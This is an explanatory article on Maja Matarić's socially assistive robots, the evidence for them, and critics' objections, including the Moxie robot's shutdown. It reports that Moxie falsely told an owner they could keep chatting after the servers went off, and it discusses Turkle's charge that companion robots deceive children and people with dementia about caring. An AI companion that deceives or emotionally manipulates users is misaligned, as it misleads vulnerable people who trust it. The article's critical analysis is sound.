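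The trial should help to test another of Matarić's strong claims. "Personalization is why these interventions work," she told Communications of the ACM. Yet in the dormitory study, Blossom had the same voice and gray cover for everyone and carried nothing over from one session to the next. It responded to what the student had just typed, but so did the chatbot. The abstract for an NIH grant on which Matarić is the principal investigator is more modest than her interview. According to the abstract, it is "unknown how SARs can enhance CBT" (SARs are socially assistive robots).

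The trial can't test her claim about bodies because every student in it gets a robot. The preparatory studies that Kian and colleagues published in September 2026 can't test it either. In one, 103 anxious students each did three exercises with Blossom in a single laboratory session. Their stress, anxiety and negative mood fell substantially, but the study had no comparison group, so the cause could have been the exercises, the robot or an hour and a half in a quiet room.

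Four other students took Blossom home for six weeks. They liked it and found the website easy to use, though all four had technical problems, such as lost answers and interruptions in the robot's speech. They had to type their replies on a laptop, and one student looked at it so much that she was unsure whether she was interacting with the robot or the website. Three of the four wanted to speak to Blossom instead, and the lab has since added speech input. Kian and colleagues recommend that future trials include a group that uses the website without a robot, which is the comparison most needed to test Matarić's claim.

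## What limits does she set on robot companionship, and what do critics add?

The students in the dormitory study did their exercises alone with a desktop robot, and Matarić sees a danger in that kind of company. She told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that intelligent agents could make vulnerable people even more isolated, because somebody will tell them to "just rely on their agent". She said the relationship "has to be human-human-agent", with the agent connecting people to each other, so nobody should have to choose between human company and a machine's.

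### What "human-human-agent" asks of a robot

An autistic child who plays with a robot for an hour every afternoon may be learning to play with other children, or may be learning to prefer the robot. Time spent with the robot doesn't show which, so it can't be used to judge success. Someone has to measure how much the child plays with other children, preferably with the robot switched off.

Matarić has described two ways for a robot to bring this about. On the California Science Center podcast, she presented Kiwi as a practice partner. Four years earlier, she told Plackis-Cheng (2016) in *Maja Matarić is Building Your New Buddy* that many children won't play with classmates in special education but love robots, so they will want to play with an autistic child who owns one. She called the robot a "social bridge".

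A robot that serves as a practice partner needs a different design from one that serves as a bridge between children. A practice partner should teach skills that the child can use without it, and should eventually become unnecessary. A bridge has to be present while the children play together. It has to notice both of them, pass the turn from one to the other, and not be so entertaining that the visitor plays with the robot and ignores its owner. Matarić gave no results for either in these interviews, but her lab has worked on robots that deal with several people. Her CV lists two doctoral theses on the subject, by Elaine Short in 2017 and Christopher Birmingham in 2023.

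Much of the evidence for robot company, however, comes from studies in which each person used a robot alone. The dormitory study measured students' distress, not whether they saw more of their friends. In the Tokyo trial, older people felt less lonely but did not see or speak to friends and relatives significantly more. Feeling less lonely is good for them, but a robot that replaced human company could produce the same result.

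Design can't remove all of the danger, because Matarić worries partly about what schools, insurers and tired relatives will do once a robot is available. Even if a robot suggests that its owner phone a daughter, the daughter may not answer. In *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026), a child-development expert raises a similar worry that AI toys, while showing real promise, may crowd out the human relationships that children need most.

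### Privacy, bias and dehumanization

The notes to Matarić's 2025 interview with ACM ByteCast mention privacy, bias and ethics, and list "the dehumanization of AI interactions" among her concerns about the future. They don't explain what she meant by it.

She said more about privacy in an interview with Psychotherapy Networker during the pandemic. Keeping a user's data on the robot is more secure than sending it to a company's servers, but then the robot can't learn from everyone else's data. "Machine learning comes from data," she said. She also argued that people had already given up their privacy, since her phone captured everything around it. She said consumers would have to decide where to draw the line with robots.

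The comparison with a phone understates the privacy risk of robots. The user of a socially assistive robot may be six years old or have dementia, and can't be expected to draw that line. The robot is also meant to get people to talk about themselves. Students in the dormitory study disclosed more to the robot over time, which the researchers reasonably counted in its favor, but a robot that works well in this way also collects more sensitive data.

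Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, a privacy review of a talking robot for children, notes that the maker's privacy policy asked parents to teach their children never to give personal information without permission. A five-year-old would probably struggle to follow that rule while telling a robot about a bad day at school.

Disability Scoop's *Why Robots Are Not Effective Autism Support Tools* gives examples of AI bias against disabled people from a researcher named Rizvi. AI systems have scored résumés lower for mentioning work in disability agencies, and content filters have rejected posts about disability as toxic. When the people who label the training data disagree over whether a sentence insults disabled people, developers usually go with the majority, which could mean outvoting the one disabled person in the group. None of these examples involves a robot, but many social robots now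 get their speech from LLMs, so an autistic child could hear the same prejudices from a robot.

### Sherry Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and professor at MIT, has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. In The New Yorker's 2009 feature on robots that care, she asked what human purpose encouraging such attachments served. Psychotherapy Networker quotes her as calling it "dealing in deception about what is fundamentally human", namely conversation, attachment and nurturing.

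Turkle had made the argument at greater length in the London Review of Books (2006), where she described a woman who felt that Paro, the robotic seal, understood her. Turkle wrote that Paro understood nothing. She argued that such machines push "Darwinian" buttons, for example by making eye contact, and people respond as though they were in a relationship. She also asked whether plans to give robots to children and old people make us less likely to look for other ways to care for them.

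Matarić agrees with her critics on much of the psychology. When Plackis-Cheng remarked that people become attached to robots, Matarić replied, "That's what we are trying to leverage." She disagrees with critics about whether using that attachment is acceptable, and she usually argues that the robot supplements human contact.

Robohub's *Nursing Grandma with a robot* (2014), by the head of a company that sells healthcare avatars, contrasts Turkle's view with Matarić's care-gap argument, quoting what she told the San Jose Mercury News. Matarić told Psychotherapy Networker that humans "will always be better at therapy", and that the robot is for the hours when a therapist can't be present.

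This is a fair answer to the fear of replacement, at least in the short run. If nobody was going to sit with a patient at three in the morning, a robot that does so replaces nobody. But Turkle was asking about the longer run. Whatever its designer intended, a robot may make the hours alone tolerable enough that nobody pays for a person to be there. Matarić comes close to conceding this when she worries that people will tell the vulnerable to rely on their agent.

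Calling the robot a supplement to human company doesn't answer the charge that it deceives people. A woman whose son visits every afternoon can be just as wrong about what the robot understood that morning as someone who has no visitors.

A better reply would be that users know what the robot is and want it anyway. ASME's *The Robotic Moment* recounts Turkle's own story of a graduate student named Anne, who told her that she would swap her boyfriend for a robot that behaved caringly, and would be happy to "produce the illusion" that somebody was with her. Nobody is deceiving Anne, so the objection to her robot has to be that she would be settling for too little, or in the article's phrase, for "friendship without mutuality", since a robot has no needs of its own. Whether that would leave her worse off is partly an empirical question, and a few weeks with a robot is too short a time to tell.

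Not everyone is as clear about it as Anne. Erin Reilly, a psychologist at a federal hospital in Massachusetts, tried a tabletop robot called Jibo with veterans in chronic pain, and one of them said afterwards, "I feel like it really cares about me." The veteran may only have been speaking loosely. Young children and people with dementia are more likely to mean it literally, so Turkle's charge is strongest for some of the people Matarić most wants to help.

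At an MIT panel on AI toys in October 2026, Turkle said that AI was "de-skilling" children and that chatbots should stop using the first person (Daniel, 2026, *Children, AI, and chatbots*). A programmer could easily stop a robot from saying "I". If Matarić is right about bodies, though, much of the effect would remain, because a robot that looks at a child or seems to breathe still triggers the responses Turkle describes, even when it is silent.

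### Embodied and Moxie

Families have already tested a commercial version of these ideas in Moxie, a robot made by Embodied, the company Matarić co-founded. Moxie reached customers more than two years after she stepped down as chief science officer. Crowe (2021) reports in *Paolo Pirjanian joins Calibrate Ventures as venture partner* that shipping began on 19 March 2021, with 10,000 families on the waiting list. Matarić kept some ties to the company after leaving that post. Her CV for January 2025 still lists her as a co-founder, and one of her former doctoral students, who had written a thesis on personalization, went to work there.

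Moxie was a blue robot for children aged five to ten, about 15 inches tall, with big green eyes on an animated face. It took children through "missions", told jokes, taught breathing exercises and used an LLM to talk about whatever they liked. It cost $1,499 at first and $799 by the end.

In an advertisement that Psychotherapy Networker describes, a withdrawn boy named Riley tells Moxie that a friend doesn't want to play with him anymore. By the end of the week, he has made up with the friend and written his parents a note saying how much he loves them. The advertisement uses the "human-human-agent" idea to sell Moxie, though hardly any adult helps Riley.

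IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reports that Moxie got "tired" and went to sleep if a child tried to do too much at once. But Embodied, the company that made it, also had 20 people producing new content, because its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, knew that children quickly lose interest in robots. A company that sells companionship has as much reason to bring the child back the next day as it has to limit each session.

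In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that a lead investor had pulled out at the last minute, that the robots would probably stop working within days, and that the company couldn't afford refunds. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied offered parents a letter to help them explain this to their children.

Some owners filmed their goodbyes. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes a woman named Heather asking Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf after the company turned it off. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", which was untrue. She told it that she loved it, and it replied, "I love you too." Turkle usually criticizes what a robot's manner implies, but here the robot also told its owner something false about a matter that was important to her.

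Children took the closure harder. Sara Harrison reported on it in a 2026 article for MIT Technology Review. In the passage that Longreads reprinted, one child wails, "I don't want her to leave." A parent wrote online that their autistic child was "devastated". The passage includes no comment from Matarić.

Videos of the shutdown show that some children grieved, but it is hard to say how common such distress was. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found 11 distinct videos about the shutdown on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, while Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Many families never post videos, and those whose children weren't upset had little reason to.

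Yang and colleagues then showed four of the clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. They most often blamed the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. The clips showed children in distress, which probably encouraged people to look for someone to blame. Still, one participant pointed out that programming a companion to "more or less simulate death" had been a design choice.

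In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied announced free software that let families keep using Moxie at home without the company's servers. Owners first had to install an update, and the company planned to switch the servers off by 30 January. It offered no technical support or guarantees and referred questions to Reddit. It was still looking for a long-term "home" for Moxie.

Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie "damage control" because it came late and was too technical for many parents. That seems harsh, since Embodied had run out of money, but the company could have built the software while it still had some. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, reach a similar conclusion from the company's announcements and owners' reactions online. Embodied had planned no proper farewell, so parents had to handle the technical work and the grief.

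### When a robot depends on a company's servers

Moxie's microphone and face were in the child's bedroom, but the software that decided what to say ran on servers that Embodied paid for. The filter that kept conversations suitable for children also ran on those servers, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*. Embodied's letter about OpenMoxie does not mention a replacement for the filter.

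The company pays for every reply a robot like this gives. As a child becomes more attached, they talk more and the bill rises, so the price of the robot can't cover it forever. The company needs subscriptions or new investors. If it runs out of both, all its robots stop working at about the same time, even those that aren't broken.

This had happened before with Jibo. The company behind it announced in late 2018 that it was closing, and the robot told its owners that its servers would soon be shut off. One girl wrote to the robot, "If I had enough money, you and your company would be saved." A new owner later revived Jibo. Embodied started shipping Moxie after all of this, so it had reason to know the risk.

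Matarić argues for storing robots' data in the cloud. Robots that pool their data can learn from one another's users, but they also depend on whoever runs the servers. In her lab's test with older people, the change in behavior ended when the lab took the robot away. If that is typical, a user whose robot's maker goes bankrupt loses the health benefit as well as the companion.

Yang and colleagues' participants most often suggested that a robot should keep some basic functions offline. Consumer groups had already written to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 about products that stop working without their maker's software. They wanted companies to guarantee a minimum period of support and keep the main functions working without an internet connection. Popular Science doubted that this was possible for an AI robot like Moxie. That doubt seems a little too strong, because Embodied found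 a way, with OpenMoxie, to run the robot without the company's servers after running out of money.

Pataranutaporn (2026), of the MIT Media Lab, proposes another approach, in which AI companions have a built-in life cycle that the user knows about from the start. By the time the companion ends, the user should have learned skills for relationships with people. This would suit Kiwi well, because a child who has learned to play with other children no longer needs the robot, but it would suit an isolated 85-year-old much less well.

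### Why so few robots are on sale

Matarić's forecasts have been optimistic. In February 2016 she told Plackis-Cheng that the first socially assistive robots would probably be in homes within five years, starting in Asia, where the consumer market was easier to enter. In October 2020 she estimated that it would take another two or three years, and in 2024 she said that consumers still had nothing suitable to buy.

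The 2020 forecast was right in a narrow sense, since Moxie shipped five months later. Mother Jones reports that companies now sell about a dozen models to teachers and families of children with disabilities, with prices starting at $1,000. Her stricter 2024 standard required a robot to be affordable, safe and accessible. She didn't mention Moxie, which was on sale for $799 during most of that year, but she presumably thought it failed at least one of these requirements.

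She mainly blames a lack of money. Investors put most of their robotics funding into machines that handle objects, she said, because they want to automate manufacturing and don't see the opportunity in social robots. The National Science Foundation has a tiny budget, the Defense Department has other aims, and the National Institutes of Health rarely pays for this kind of technology. In 2016 she also mentioned investors' fear of being liable if someone tripped over the robot.

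Embodied's history only partly supports this. The company closed because an investor withdrew, but according to Harrison it had struggled to make money even as Moxie reached more homes. Investors may have understood the opportunity and concluded that families wouldn't pay what the robot cost to run.

Some companies are still trying to build companion robots. In May 2026 Colin Angle, who used to run the maker of the Roomba, unveiled a prototype of the Familiar, a furry robot whose personality develops as its owner gets to know it. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, quotes him promising "machines that can build and sustain human connection". He appears to mean a connection between a person and the machine, which is the part of "human-human-agent" that Matarić thinks is not enough.

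Her lab's own response is Blossom, the robot from the dormitory study. Guy Hoffman's lab at Cornell University designed the original. Matarić's lab rebuilt it with 3D-printed parts, which made it much cheaper, and added patterns for covers that people can sew or crochet. The plans are free, and she said one costs about $230 to build. The kit is meant for high school and college students, who can put it together themselves, but a frail person living alone would need someone else to do it.

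Because Blossom's plans are free, its body would also remain available if a company went bankrupt. Its ability to converse is less secure, because in the dormitories it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can keep running.
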